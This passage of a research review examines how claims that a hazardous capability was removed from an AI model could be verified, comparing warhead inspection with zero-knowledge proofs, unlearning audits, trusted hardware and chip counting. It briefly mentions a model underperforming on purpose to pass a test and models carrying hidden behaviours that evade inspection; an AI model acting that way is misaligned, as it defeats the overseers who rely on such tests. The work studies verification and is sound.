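The MIT group's second method uses slow neutrons, which isotopes also absorb at characteristic energies. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (Engel and Danagoulian, 2019) tested the method with molybdenum and tungsten in place of two isotopes of plutonium. Each measurement took about five minutes. The system rejected two cylinders with the wrong mixture of metals. It accepted a box with the right mixture when the beam hit the box head-on, but rejected it after a 45-degree turn. It accepted a matching cylinder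 at all three angles tested. Slow neutrons barely penetrate explosives, so the host would have to take the warhead apart first and submit only its plutonium component.

Neither MIT method is a zero-knowledge proof. Vavrek and colleagues acknowledge that an inspector with the full readings might be able to combine them to infer something about the warhead. They suggest putting extra plates of secret thickness in the beam so that the inspector could infer only an upper limit. *Nuclear disarmament verification via resonant phenomena*, an earlier simulation of the neutron method, used a more elaborate mask and described the result as the basis for a zero-knowledge proof. Engel and Danagoulian used a simpler filter and say they aimed to protect most useful information, but not necessarily all of it.

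The Princeton method protects the host better, while the MIT methods are better at catching substitutes. A combination might do both, but no one has published a test of one on real weapon components. In 2023, *Homomorphic inference of deep neural networks for zero-knowledge verification of nuclear warheads* described another approach, which runs a neural network on encrypted data.

### The Sandia review

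On September 3, 2014, specialists in cryptography, radiation detection and arms control met at Sandia National Laboratories to examine the *Nature* protocol in a tabletop exercise. One of them had also taken part in an exercise that the protocol's inventors organized to look for weaknesses. *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise* (Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues, 2015) describes the Sandia group's conclusions.

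The panel thought the most valuable part was the inspector's last-minute choice of which detectors to use on which item. This choice gives the inspector some confidence in the result even if the host owns the equipment and takes the measurements, and it could work with other kinds of detector. The panel also liked the preloading. After a successful test the detectors contain nothing secret, so the inspector could take them away and examine them, which an inspector using an information barrier could not do.

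But the panel doubted that the protocol was zero-knowledge in the cryptographic sense. A computer can finish a simple digital proof in seconds and repeat it as often as necessary. A warhead measurement might take tens of minutes to hours, and the panel thought more than a few tens of measurements per item would be impractical. Cryptographers also design these proofs so that the verifier cannot use the record to convince anyone else, since the verifier could have invented it. In arms control, however, other countries may want evidence that the host and the inspector have not colluded.

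The panel's main security concern was honest mistakes. If someone put a container slightly out of position, the edges of the parts inside could show up in the totals. If the neutron source never came on, the inspector would see the entire preload, which is a negative of the secret image. Errors too small to notice in one inspection could add up over many.

The risk of leaks also makes the equipment hard to test. Chemical weapons inspectors check their instrument with a known mixture. Warhead inspectors would want to see the system reject a known fake, but a rejection reveals part of the preload. The panel warned that without such a test, every item could be an empty container and every preload could be a uniform image that matches it.

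The Princeton team's later work addresses several of these problems, although it does not present the solutions as a reply to Sandia. Testing 26 items at once reduces the need for repetition. To prevent leaks, the 2015 talk at Los Alamos proposed photographing the detectors on film and leaving the film undeveloped while the host examined the detectors in private. The host would release the detectors if they revealed nothing secret, and the inspector would then compare them with the developed photographs. This prevents the host from altering the results, but a host that found a problem could still refuse to release the detectors. The inspector would not know whether the cause was a misplaced container or a fake warhead. Marleau and colleagues had similarly argued that letting the host withhold results would weaken the value of the inspector's choice.

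Both groups also suggested shuffling the detectors before anyone counts the bubbles. The inspector could then see that some totals were wrong but not which part of the warhead they came from. The 2016 version of the protocol lets the inspector choose some of the detectors afterward, clear their bubbles and expose them again. That would show that the detectors respond to neutrons, but not that the whole system would reject a fake.

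### Where the reference warhead comes from

The Sandia panel saw no way to avoid using a reference warhead that inspectors already accept as genuine. It also knew of no way to compare an item with a reference measured at an earlier inspection, so the reference would have to be present each time, and both sides would have to keep it under seal for as long as the inspections continued. The panel listed a protocol that could compare items measured at different inspections as a subject for research.

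The inventors agree that the problem is open. Princeton University's announcement of the 2016 experiment listed obtaining and confirming the reference among the important questions still to resolve (Princeton University, 2016). Vavrek and colleagues say a complete answer would require classified knowledge of how a country tracks its weapons. A verifier comparing a filtered AI model with an unfiltered one supplied by the developer would have a similar difficulty.

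Engel and Danagoulian, like Kütt and Glaser, favor choosing a deployed warhead at random. Inspectors would arrive at the missile base unannounced and help guard the weapon on the way to the test site. Marleau and colleagues suggest taking several warheads from a large force and checking that they match one another. A mixture of real and fake warheads would fail to match. If a tenth of the warheads were fakes, the chance of picking three fakes would be about one in a thousand. But if all the deployed warheads were identical fakes, they would pass, because the protocol tests only whether the items match.

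## Cryptographic proofs about models and removal procedures

Warhead inspectors have to adapt zero-knowledge proofs to noisy measurements of physical objects. An AI model is a file of numbers, and everything it does is a calculation, so a developer can use these proofs in their original digital form. The verifier then relies on mathematics rather than on a detector or a protected chip. But each proof covers only one exact statement, and a developer might want to prove four different things about a removal:

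1. Identity: this is the model that the developer committed to.
2. Score: this model scored below an agreed limit on this test.
3. Procedure: the developer ran this removal procedure on the model.
4. Absence: nobody can get this model to show the capability.

Published methods address identity, scores and procedures, at very different costs. Absence is harder because it is not a statement about one computation. Let s(W) be the score of a model with weights W on a fixed test, and L the agreed limit. The statement about the score is

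s(W) ≤ L

The developer can run this calculation once and prove the result. The statement about absence is

s(A(W)) ≤ L for every attempt A

where an attempt may reword the questions, connect the model to other software or train it further. Even with a limit on what each attempt may cost, there are far too many to run, and some will use techniques that nobody has invented yet. A developer could prove the results of a fixed list of attempts, but that would be a longer list of scores. Xu and colleagues' definition of removal has the same limit, since it covers only the attacks that someone has tested.

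### Committing to the weights

The simplest commitment is a hash of the whole file. Many proof systems use a Merkle tree instead. The developer cuts the weights into pieces, hashes each piece, and hashes the hashes in pairs until one value, the root, is left. Changing any weight changes the root. The developer can later show that one piece belongs to the model by revealing that piece and a few hashes, without sharing the rest of the file.

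If a model's weights are public, anyone can calculate the root and check it. If they are private, an outsider can learn from the root only that the developer has committed to some file, which could contain random numbers. A commitment becomes useful when several proofs refer to it, because they must then all be about the same model.

Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives an example of a rule that rival countries might agree on. Developers would commit every saved version of a model, and its training data, to at least one independent body. A verifier would then have a fixed record of the model from before and after a removal.

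### Proving an answer without showing the weights

To prove what a model answered, the developer proves the statement "I know weights that match this commitment, and a model with those weights gives this answer to this question." The commitment, question and answer can all be public, while the weights and the numbers the model computes along the way stay secret.

*NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) proves one layer at a time that a language model used its committed weights. A language model passes its input through a stack of layers, each with its own weights. Each layer's proof shows that the layer used its part of the committed weights, and includes short commitments to the layer's input and output. The auditor checks every proof and confirms that each layer's output matches the next layer's input. A developer who swapped the weights of even one layer would fail these checks.

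Most of the work inside a layer consists of multiplying numbers and adding up the products. A method called sumcheck lets the auditor check a huge sum without repeating it. Suppose the developer claims that

T = Σ g(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

where each x is 0 or 1, so the sum has 2ⁿ terms. In the first round, the developer sends a short formula that gives the total for any value of x₁, with the other variables still summed. The auditor checks that its values at 0 and 1 add up to T, then replaces x₁ with a random number. They do the same for each remaining variable. After n rounds, the auditor has only one value of g left to check, and the developer proves that value from the commitments. A sum of about a billion terms takes 30 rounds.

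If T is false, the developer has to send a false formula at some step. Two different short formulas agree at only a few points, so the false one goes undetected only if the random number is one of those points. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports a corresponding error of 2⁻¹⁰³, or about one in 10³¹, for a complete system. For operations that are not sums or products, such as exponentials, the developer proves that each result appears in a public table.

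These proofs work with whole numbers, so the developer has to convert the model to a whole-number version. Models normally use rounded decimals, whose last digits can change with the hardware and the order of the additions. Solberg's conversion of Qwen2.5-32B, a model with 32 billion weights, gave the same most likely next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. Converted versions of two newer models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and mathematics.

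The proof applies only to the converted model. A verifier should therefore compare converted versions of the models from before and after a removal, or the conversion's effect might look like part of the removal. The company would also have to serve the converted version to its customers, since otherwise the proof would apply to a slightly different model from the one they use.

### Proving a test score

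Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, describe a protocol for proving a score on questions that the developer did not know in advance:

1. The auditor chooses the scoring rule and the range of acceptable results.
2. The developer commits to the weights.
3. The auditor chooses the questions and sends them to the developer.
4. The developer runs the model and returns the score with a zero-knowledge proof.
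5. The auditor checks the proof and accepts if the score is in the range.

Because the commitment fixes the weights before the developer sees the questions, the developer cannot train the model to do badly on those particular questions. The usual scoring rule adds up −log p, where p is the probability the model assigns to each correct token. This can suit a claim of removal better than counting right and wrong answers, because the score also reflects correct answers that the model would rarely give. The rule is less suitable for tasks such as breaking into a practice network, where the result also depends on software outside the model.

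The protocol hides the weights from the auditor, but the developer has to read the auditor's questions to answer them, so the auditor needs new questions for the next model. A secure enclave can keep both the weights and the questions secret, but only if the developer and the auditor trust the chip.

A low score is also easier to arrange than a high one. A developer could commit to a model that is bad at everything and prove, correctly, that it failed a test on biological weapons. The same protocol could prove that the committed model does well on ordinary tasks, which would rule out the crudest substitution. This second proof would not rule out a model that still has the capability but refuses the questions or underperforms on purpose, because a proof confirms the score but not the reason for it. Liang and colleagues warn against reading such a certificate as a general guarantee of safety.

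### Model sizes and proving times

These proofs have become much faster. *ZKTorch* (2025) reported 599 seconds for GPT-2, a 2019 model with about 117 million weights, which was already six times faster than an earlier system on the same machine. By November 2026, Solberg could prove a calculation by a model more than 250 times as large in 92.5 seconds. (Part of the difference comes from hardware, since *ZKTorch* used ordinary processors and Solberg used a GPU.)

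That month, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which lets a provider commit to a model and then prove that each response came from that model. The table compares three recent systems, each running on a single GPU. The speeds in the first two rows are calculated from the reported times.

| Source of the figures | Model | Weights | Tokens proved per second | Proof size | Hides the weights |
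|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 12 | 19.9 MiB | Yes |
| Solberg, for Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 32 billion | 44 | 134.8 MiB | No |
| Solberg, for FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | 400.7 billion | 111 | 18.8 MB | Yes |

FlashProve can handle the largest model at the highest speed partly because Llama 4 Maverick uses only about 16 billion of its weights for each token. The first row is the least certain because Liang and colleagues timed the separate operations on artificial numbers and added up the results, rather than proving a complete answer from a real model. They used the same method to estimate 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights and 512 tokens of text.

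Other teams have worked on models of similar size. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reports one run on a 70-billion-weight model, with proofs for a sample of its layers. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) converted DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, into a form that allows such proofs, but describes the work as computationally intensive on ordinary processors.

Proving an answer still takes far more computing than producing it. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives an overhead of 70 to 95 times, and Solberg measured 41 to 50 times for Sable. Proving the answer to every customer's question would be expensive, but the cost is affordable for a test. Solberg estimates 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens. At that price, proving separate answers to all 1,520 WMDP biology questions would cost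 about $97 and take one GPU about 39 hours.

The systems also differ in what they prove about an answer. By default, FlashProve checks one token, the most likely continuation of up to 1,024 tokens of text. An optional setting checks every token of a reply by a looser standard. According to Solberg, FlashProve does not check random sampling, and a truncated reply passes as a complete one. This would matter for a claim of removal, because an incomplete answer can earn a low score. Sable covers the whole reply, including where it stops, and handles up to 16,384 tokens.

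But Sable is not zero-knowledge. Solberg calculates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a private model's weights, and a test of 1,520 questions with 14 attempts at each would exceed that number. Sable is therefore meant for models with public weights. FlashProve hides the weights, but each commitment can serve at most 688,127 batches.

### Proving that training steps took place

Unlearning is a form of training, so proving that a developer ran an unlearning procedure means proving its training steps. Each step involves an ordinary run of the model, a second pass that calculates how to adjust each weight, and the adjustment itself. Removal needs to happen only once, so a slow proof might be acceptable, as Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) say of training in general in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*.

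Even so, the published systems are far from practical for large language models. Liang and colleagues list a 2024 system called Kaizen, which takes 882 seconds to prove one training step for an image network with 10.1 million weights. At that rate, proving the 10,000 fine-tuning steps in *Deep Ignorance* would take 102 days, even for a network several hundred times smaller than the models in that study. Another system took 100 hours to certify private training of a model with 41,000 weights.

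The amount of computation needed varies greatly with the method. *VeriLoRA* (2025) reports that a system called zkDL can prove a single pass of training for image networks with tens of millions of weights in under a minute. *VeriLoRA*'s own method proves a kind of fine-tuning that takes less computation, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. The proof shows that the developer calculated the updates correctly from specified data, while keeping the details confidential. A developer could use such a method to prove a light form of unlearning, but the original weights would remain intact.

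Liang and colleagues avoid the problem by proving only how the finished model performs. The computation their proof requires therefore does not grow with the length of training, but the proof establishes nothing about how the developer produced the model.

### Checking a claim of unlearning

Most research on verifying unlearning concerns personal data and does not use full cryptographic proofs. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025) divides the methods into two groups. Behavioral methods test the model's responses, for example by checking whether it still responds to the deleted records as it does to training data. Parametric methods, which examine the weights or quantities calculated from them, can offer theoretical guarantees but require information from inside the model.

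Xue and colleagues cite work in which a model passed one verification check and failed another, and they warn that a provider could publish only the favorable result. Zhou and colleagues showed in experiments that a provider can easily fake the behavioral evidence.

A different approach is to build the audit into the unlearning method. *TrustErase* (Hendrix, Russo and colleagues, 2026) adds a small set of weights to an image classifier, together with a secret table of numbers called a passport. Each passport makes the classifier forget a different class of images. An authority that holds the private originals of the added weights can reconstruct the passport from the released model and check that it matches the one the developer declared.

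The method worked on small, standard image datasets, and the developer can switch to another passport without retraining. The audit confirms that the released model has the declared configuration. But the underlying classifier never changes, and the knowledge meant to be forgotten remains in the base weights, so the result is closer to suppression than to removal.

### Audits as a hypothesis test

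*Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026) treats an unlearning audit as a statistical test. The auditor has to decide whether the model was trained without the deleted data, or was trained on all the data and the company then tried to make it unlearn the deleted data.

The calculation assumes that the company uses "certified" unlearning, which has a proven limit, ε, on how far the resulting model can differ from one trained without the data. For any set of possible models, the probability that unlearning produces a model in the set is at most e^ε times the probability that training without the data does, plus a tiny allowance δ. The same bound holds with the two probabilities swapped. Complete erasure means ε is 0, and larger values allow more of the data's influence to remain.

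The smallest possible chance of missing incomplete unlearning in one inspection is then about

ξ · e^(−ε), where ξ = 1 − δ − (false alarm rate)

If the company fails the audit whenever any of m inspections raises an alarm, the chance of catching it is

1 − ξ^m · e^(−mε)

With three inspections, each with a 5% false alarm rate, an auditor would catch a company with an ε of 1 about 96% of the time, but one with an ε of 0.1 only about 36% of the time. A company that had erased everything would still fail about 14% of the time.

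These are best cases. Lin and colleagues assume that the auditor always has the most powerful test possible and knows what share of the data the company had to delete. They also assume that inspections are independent, although they acknowledge that tests of the same model may share errors. Their formula for the accuracy lost through unlearning comes from the theory of problems with a single best solution, but training a large neural network is not such a problem.

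In the model, an auditor may be able to inspect less as deletion requests increase, because companies respond by unlearning less thoroughly and become easier to catch. Auditors also do better if they announce how many inspections they will carry out. They can still keep the test questions secret.

Erasing the influence of particular data is not the same as removing a hazardous capability, and this problem arises before any of these calculations.

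### A correct procedure that leaves the ability in place

In *Towards Verifiable Federated Unlearning*, Nguyen, Tuler de Oliveira and colleagues (2025) distinguish two properties a verifier might want to check. Unlearning is "correct" if the company carried out the agreed procedure exactly, and "complete" if the influence of the data is gone. Cryptographic proofs give strong evidence of correctness. The researchers regard correctness as necessary for judging completeness, but not as a substitute for it.

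The main objection to relying on proofs of procedure is that a developer can follow a removal procedure correctly without removing the capability. A developer could prove that it carried out every step of circuit breaking on a model, and ordinary fine-tuning might still bring the capability back. A proof that OpenAI had cut the biology data for gpt-oss would also have been a poor guide to what the model could do. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organization RAND, makes the same point about rules in general. Confirming that a model meets a technical limit does not show whether the limit addresses the danger.

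A proof of procedure is still useful if there is good independent evidence about the procedure's effects. Suppose tests on many models had shown that a certain way of filtering data raises the resources needed to recover a capability to a known level. A verifier who could confirm that a developer had filtered its data this way would have reason to expect a similar level, without seeing the data. So far the evidence comes from a few studies of small models, and the protein study found that recovery took few resources.

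Examining the finished weights cannot always make up for this. Computer scientists have proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that some kinds of model can have hidden behaviors that nobody could feasibly detect by inspection.

Nguyen and colleagues also list reversibility as a goal of unlearning, so that people who change their minds can have their data's influence restored. To allow this, a company would keep saved versions of the old model. Those versions would defeat the purpose of removing a hazardous capability, so a system designed for privacy requests could be the wrong one to adopt.

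### Trusted hardware and repeated computation

Until proofs of training become practical for large models, a verifier could rely on hardware that records what the developer did. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) describes a demonstration by the Future of Life Institute and the company Mithril Security. The demonstration used a Trusted Platform Module, a security chip found in most servers, to record hashes of the system's software as the computer started, and then to issue a certificate linking the training code and data to the resulting weights.

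Such a certificate could tie an unlearned model to its original and to the unlearning program. The demonstration covered only fine-tuning on public data, and Aguirre and Millet say that no third party had audited the system. Nguyen and colleagues also point out that hardware attestation can show that a genuine protected processor loaded the right program, but does not guarantee that the program ran to the end without interference.

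Cankaya proposes a system that does not require the two sides to trust any chip in common, for use between rival countries. It works in four steps:

1. Simple devices on the cables of a data center, called network taps, record the data passing between the computers.
2. The verifier receives only signed hashes of these records. The developer keeps the records themselves.
3. Later, the verifier picks some of the records at random, and the developer has to enter them into a secure computing room on the site.
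4. Computers in that room repeat the calculations and compare the results. They release only an answer in a form agreed in advance.

The hashes already fix the records, so the developer cannot rewrite them after learning which ones the verifier has chosen. Cankaya proposes that each side use its own simple devices for the most sensitive functions, with cross-checks between them. Zero-knowledge proofs could replace the repeated calculations if they come to require little enough computation.

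Checking a random sample of records takes less work than checking them all. If one record in every 10,000 contains a violation, a sample of 10,000 has a 63% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 30,000 has a 95% chance. Cankaya argues that this can be enough to deter a country that wants to avoid being caught, because one failed check would expose it. Sampling works less well for a short unlearning run, which might be a few hundred steps among millions of other calculations. A verifier who wanted to confirm that run would have to ask for its records directly.

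A mismatch may also have an innocent cause, such as a hardware error or a small rounding difference. Excusing every mismatch as a malfunction weakens the deterrent, but the agreement may collapse if countries treat every one as cheating. Cankaya thinks they need an agreed procedure for investigating mismatches, with more disclosure at each stage. The design is a working draft, and Cankaya asks other experts to find its faults.

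### Matching the tested model to the one in service

A company could have the unlearned model tested but keep the original in service. Anchuri and colleagues mention the related worry of "fairwashing", in which a provider serves users a biased model and shows auditors an unbiased one.

A verifier can use commitments to detect whether a company is serving customers a different model from the one tested. If the proof of the test score and the proofs attached to customers' answers all refer to the same commitment, the same weights produced the score and the answers. FlashProve could supply the proofs for customers' answers. To limit the cost, a company might prove only some of its answers, but the verifier would have to choose which ones after the company had sent them. Otherwise, the company could use the tested model only for answers it expected to be checked.

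Anchuri and colleagues propose a check that needs much less computation. The provider commits to all the numbers that its model computed for an answer. The verifier then picks a random path back through the network, from the output to the input, and checks the calculation at each point on the path. This takes the provider milliseconds rather than minutes, but it reveals some of the model's internal values.

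The guarantee applies to a substitute that behaves very differently from the promised model. An unlearned model and its original may behave much alike except on the removed subject and closely related ones, as in Li and colleagues' experiment. The low-compute check therefore gives the weakest assurance against passing off the original as the unlearned model, which is the main concern here. A verifier would do better with an exact proof or an exact repetition.

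Network taps could let a verifier check a whole data center instead of individual answers. Countries might agree on a list of approved models, and the verifier would rerun random samples of the recorded work to confirm that only those models were running. The records could also help show that a company had not secretly trained the capability back into an approved model.

### Copies that nobody declared

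None of these methods can prove that the original model no longer exists. A commitment fixes the contents of one file, and a proof about that file is valid whether or not the developer has kept another. Even a perfect proof that the developer ran an unlearning procedure shows only that the procedure produced new weights from the old ones.

Verifiers can try to establish that no undeclared copy is running. Baker and colleagues separate this into accounting for all the work done in known data centers and finding data centers that a country has hidden. For known data centers, they suggest using measurements such as electricity use to compare the declared work with the total the chips could have done. Work the declarations do not explain could be a sign of a secret model.

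Their proposals are aimed at very large projects, which they define as thousands of AI chips running for several months. Training a leading model takes computing on that scale, but running a finished one can take much less. Solberg ran a 32-billion-weight model and produced the proofs on a single GPU. A retained copy could therefore operate well below the scale that such a system monitors. A copy that sits unused on a disk does no calculations, so a network tap or a power meter would have nothing to record.

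For violations that the technical measures miss, Baker and colleagues suggest whistleblower programs, interviews with staff and national intelligence. These need no new technology, but how well they would work is unclear. Whistleblowing, for example, depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are, and keeping one extra copy of a file may take only a few people.

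## Where the comparison with warheads holds and where it fails

Warhead inspectors and AI evaluators both check a valuable object whose owner wants to keep it secret. Whether evaluators can borrow the inspectors' methods depends on how closely a model resembles a warhead. The argument for borrowing them has five premises:

1. The inspector can identify the object.
2. A trusted reference exists.
3. The dangerous part differs from the harmless part.
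4. Dismantling is hard to reverse.
5. Someone can count the copies.

A model is easier to identify than a warhead, but a removal is much easier to reverse and copies are much harder to count.

### Identification and the reference item

The 1987 INF Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked identical from the outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how experts developed equipment that could tell the two apart by measuring neutrons.

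Telling two models apart is simpler than telling two warheads apart, because the models' files have different hashes. But a new hash after a removal shows only that the developer changed something, which could be a single weight. A warhead's neutrons come from its nuclear material, so measuring them helps to show both which warhead it is and what it can do.

Fujimoto and Benz, who work at a US national laboratory, point out that trained experts can check physical measurements of this kind against objective standards. They think AI has no comparable way to detect harmful outcomes in advance, and that research on models' internal workings cannot yet produce evidence all AI experts would accept. They still defend the nuclear precedent because it is the longest record of rival superpowers building verification methods that both could trust.

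A reference is also easier to obtain for a model than for a warhead. Inspectors have no sure way to confirm that a reference warhead is genuine, whereas a developer can keep a copy of the model from before the removal or train a counterpart on unfiltered data. However, a model has to differ from its reference to pass, instead of matching it as a warhead does. A model can differ because it refuses more requests or has become worse at everything, and neither change shows that it has lost the hazardous ability.

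A model that never had the capability would be a better match for the warhead inspector's reference. Researchers have trained small models of this kind, but training a leading model this way would be expensive. Keeping the original model for comparison costs almost nothing, but it means the dangerous version still exists.

### Whether the dangerous part is separate

Nuclear inspectors benefit from a fairly clear line between civilian and military work. A country can run a power station without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium from used fuel. In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) argue that AI has no such line, because a system that helps scientists develop medicines could also help a terrorist make neurotoxins.

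The line between civilian and weapons-related nuclear work is not always sharp. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) lists some enrichment and plutonium extraction among activities that are usually legal, even though they make it easier to build a bomb later. But inspectors can at least measure how much enriched uranium a country has and how highly enriched it is.

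AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) makes a broader version of the objection, arguing that AI is a general-purpose technology and not a weapon. AI may make weapons of mass destruction easier to acquire, but so does having more people with physics doctorates, and governments don't regulate advanced degrees the way they regulate weapons. The essay also argues that even the crudest nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, whereas the strategic value of AI rises gradually with its performance.

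Actual removals suggest that how easily a capability can be separated from the rest of a model depends on the subject, since knowledge of viral proteins was much easier to separate than hacking ability. In both subjects, a capability's value changes gradually. For example, Moonshot's cuts only lowered Kimi K3.1 Pro's score on a hacking test, and a verifier would have to decide how low a score counts as removal.

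Biological weapons may be a closer comparison than nuclear ones. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) draws on work by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who contrast missile silos with biotechnology. Silos are large, fixed and easy to recognize, whereas a fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or a biological agent, and the plant around it may contain trade secrets unrelated to weapons.

The Biological Weapons Convention still has no formal verification system. Fujimoto and Benz blame the mixture of governments and private companies involved, the worldwide spread of research, and the many peaceful uses of the same techniques. They expect military AI to be even harder to verify. Harack, Trager and colleagues write in *Verification for International AI Governance* that the great powers could accept an unverified ban partly because they doubted that secret violations would seriously threaten them.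 Governments that felt threatened by a rival's AI would be less likely to accept an unverified ban.

Chemical weapons inspections are a better precedent for defenders of the comparison, because inspectors already search commercial plants while protecting trade secrets. Countries did not agree to the Chemical Weapons Convention until they had worked out how to verify it, which Harack and colleagues say took decades. But chemical inspectors have a list of chemicals to look for, and nobody has a comparable list for an ability such as hacking.

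### Reversing a removal

Dismantling a warhead does not destroy its plutonium, so a country that keeps the material could build another weapon. But the country would need a specialized plant and skilled workers, and inspectors could watch for both. Restoring a capability to a model may take only a little computing, as the study of viral proteins showed.

Harack and colleagues argue that AI is far easier to govern than cyber weapons. Someone can create a cyber weapon with a few hundred dollars' worth of ordinary hardware, whereas training even a moderately important AI system takes at least tens of millions of dollars and highly visible infrastructure. This is a good argument for monitoring the training of new models, but it doesn't help much with verifying that a capability has been removed. Someone who already has the weights can skip the expensive initial training, so restoring a capability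 may be more like creating a cyber weapon than training a leading model.

Klyman and Piliero conclude that because governments cannot keep AI from spreading, they should focus on how countries use it. One precedent they cite is the US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement, which restricted dangerous maneuvers but not the ships. Another is the permissive action link, a cryptographic lock on nuclear weapons that, by their account, the United States shared with the Soviet Union. They quote Jason Matheny, a former White House official, as saying that countries need to find its equivalent for AI. Such a lock would suppress a dangerous capability rather than remove it.

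A reversible removal can still be useful if inspections continue. The United States made this argument about its converted missile tubes under New START, and a verifier could similarly retest a model at intervals. If the weights are private, retesting would at least show whether the deployed version had regained the capability. It would not help with published weights, which anyone can retrain in private.

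### Counting chips instead of copies

Nuclear weapons need plutonium or enriched uranium, which are scarce and hard to make. AI Frontiers argues that AI has no equivalent ingredient, and that people can copy and share technical knowledge indefinitely. Harack and colleagues are more hopeful about verification in general, but they agree that it is extremely difficult to show convincingly that nobody has copied a set of data. The same difficulty applies to model weights.

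Supporters of AI treaties reply that inspectors could count the chips instead, since nobody can train or run a model without them. Baker's report, which he wrote mainly as a contractor for OpenAI, makes the historical case for this approach. He reviewed verification under three kinds of nuclear agreement: treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, US-Russian limits on weapons, and bans on nuclear tests. For each kind, the strongest widely used system had no known major failure, although countries had made few known attempts to cheat.

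Baker then considers the main obstacles to verifying rules about AI chips and finds a precedent for overcoming each one.

| Obstacle for AI | What countries accepted in nuclear arms control |
|---|---|
| Inspections might expose secrets | Nearly all states disclosed where their nuclear energy facilities were, and the two superpowers disclosed the locations of nuclear weapon bases |
| Inspections cost money and interrupt work | Countries paid for regular inspections of nuclear plants, which Baker roughly estimates cost about as much as inspecting large data centers would, or more |
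| Inspectors lack legal powers and precedents | Countries began with weak systems and strengthened them, starting with research reactors and later covering all declared nuclear facilities |

He concludes that the foreseeable difficulties would mostly be ones that countries had managed before, provided they developed affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets and set up a limited inspection system early, with powers they could expand quickly.

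This conclusion covers training that uses thousands of specialized chips. Baker says that data and algorithms are harder to track, and that nuclear arms control offers no obvious model for verifying software. He also knows of no AI counterpart to the particles that uranium enrichment scatters, which inspectors can detect at a distance. One of his sample rules would require developers to stop training a model if its hacking ability reached a set level on an objective benchmark. Reliable records from the chips might show that a developer had run the benchmark and what the score was, but not whether the benchmark measured hacking ability well.

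Baker and the critics therefore disagree less than they seem to, because he argues that inspectors can count chips and they argue that nobody can count models. But AI Frontiers also questions whether governments can control the chips, citing reports of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips into China and predicting that more efficient algorithms will reduce the need for the most advanced ones. Scale is the bigger problem for verifying removal, because running a retained copy or restoring a capability can take far fewer chips than inspectors would be looking for.

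Harack and colleagues judged that countries could not yet verify rules about the computing done in data centers, but could do so after five years of serious effort. They deliberately made pessimistic assumptions, for example that developers could spread the training of a large model across many small sites. In their design, equipment in the developer's data center records commitments to the computing done there. A second data center, in neutral territory, later checks that computing against the verifier's secret tests and releases only the result.

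The design does not cover a model that uses outside tools such as the internet. The verifier can also be highly confident in the result only if it believes the tests would catch a violation.

### Evaluating a whole state or company

The history of nuclear safeguards also shows that inspectors can check every declared item and still miss a weapons program. Under its standard agreements, the IAEA concentrated on the facilities that countries declared. Baker found that in about fifty years no state had tried to divert a significant quantity of material from one of them. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria instead built secret facilities, which the inspectors did not notice. Part of Iraq's program was in buildings next to declared sites, and it was discovered only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War.

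Baker lists several explanations experts have given for this gap. The negotiators expected intelligence agencies to report secret facilities, and thought most countries would find it too difficult to produce nuclear material on their own. They also regarded wider access as politically unacceptable. After Iraq, dozens of countries agreed to Additional Protocols, which let inspectors look for undeclared activity. Even with these powers, the IAEA is slow to conclude that a state has no undeclared nuclear material or activity. For 2021, it was still evaluating this in 60 of the 132 states that had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force.

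A developer's tested model is like a declared facility, because a clean result gives no information about what else the developer has. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) looks at how the IAEA evaluates a country as a whole. The agency's analysts compare what the country reports, what inspectors find, and what other sources reveal. Krawec examined 24 of the agency's tools for possible uses in AI. The table shows the three she discusses in most detail.

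| IAEA tool | Possible AI counterpart | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| Database of public information | Model announcements, research papers, patents and chip shipments | High, because independent researchers could build it |
| Voluntary reports | Extra disclosures by developers, such as incidents of misuse and detailed test results | Medium, because developers would have to agree |
| Itemized lists of nuclear material | Confidential lists of the hardware in each data center | Low, because no central body exists to demand them |

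The IAEA's database automatically collects news, scientific articles, company announcements and social media posts, and refreshes twice a day. Analysts check the entries and compare them with what countries have declared.

To check a claim of removal, a verifier using this approach would look for inconsistencies across everything known about the developer. Suppose a company said it had removed hacking ability from its models, but its job advertisements and research papers described work on automated attacks. The verifier would have reason to ask questions that no test of the declared model would have raised. This approach might also uncover signs of a retained copy. It would be less useful for finding an ability that the developer did not know the model still had.

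Combining methods can help if they fail for different reasons. Harack and colleagues give the example of two independent checks that a cheat has a 20% and a 5% chance of evading. The chance of evading both is 0.2 × 0.05, or 1%. Two tests of a model's knowledge may share weaknesses, but a test of the model and an inquiry into the company's conduct probably share fewer.

### Three inspections or seven

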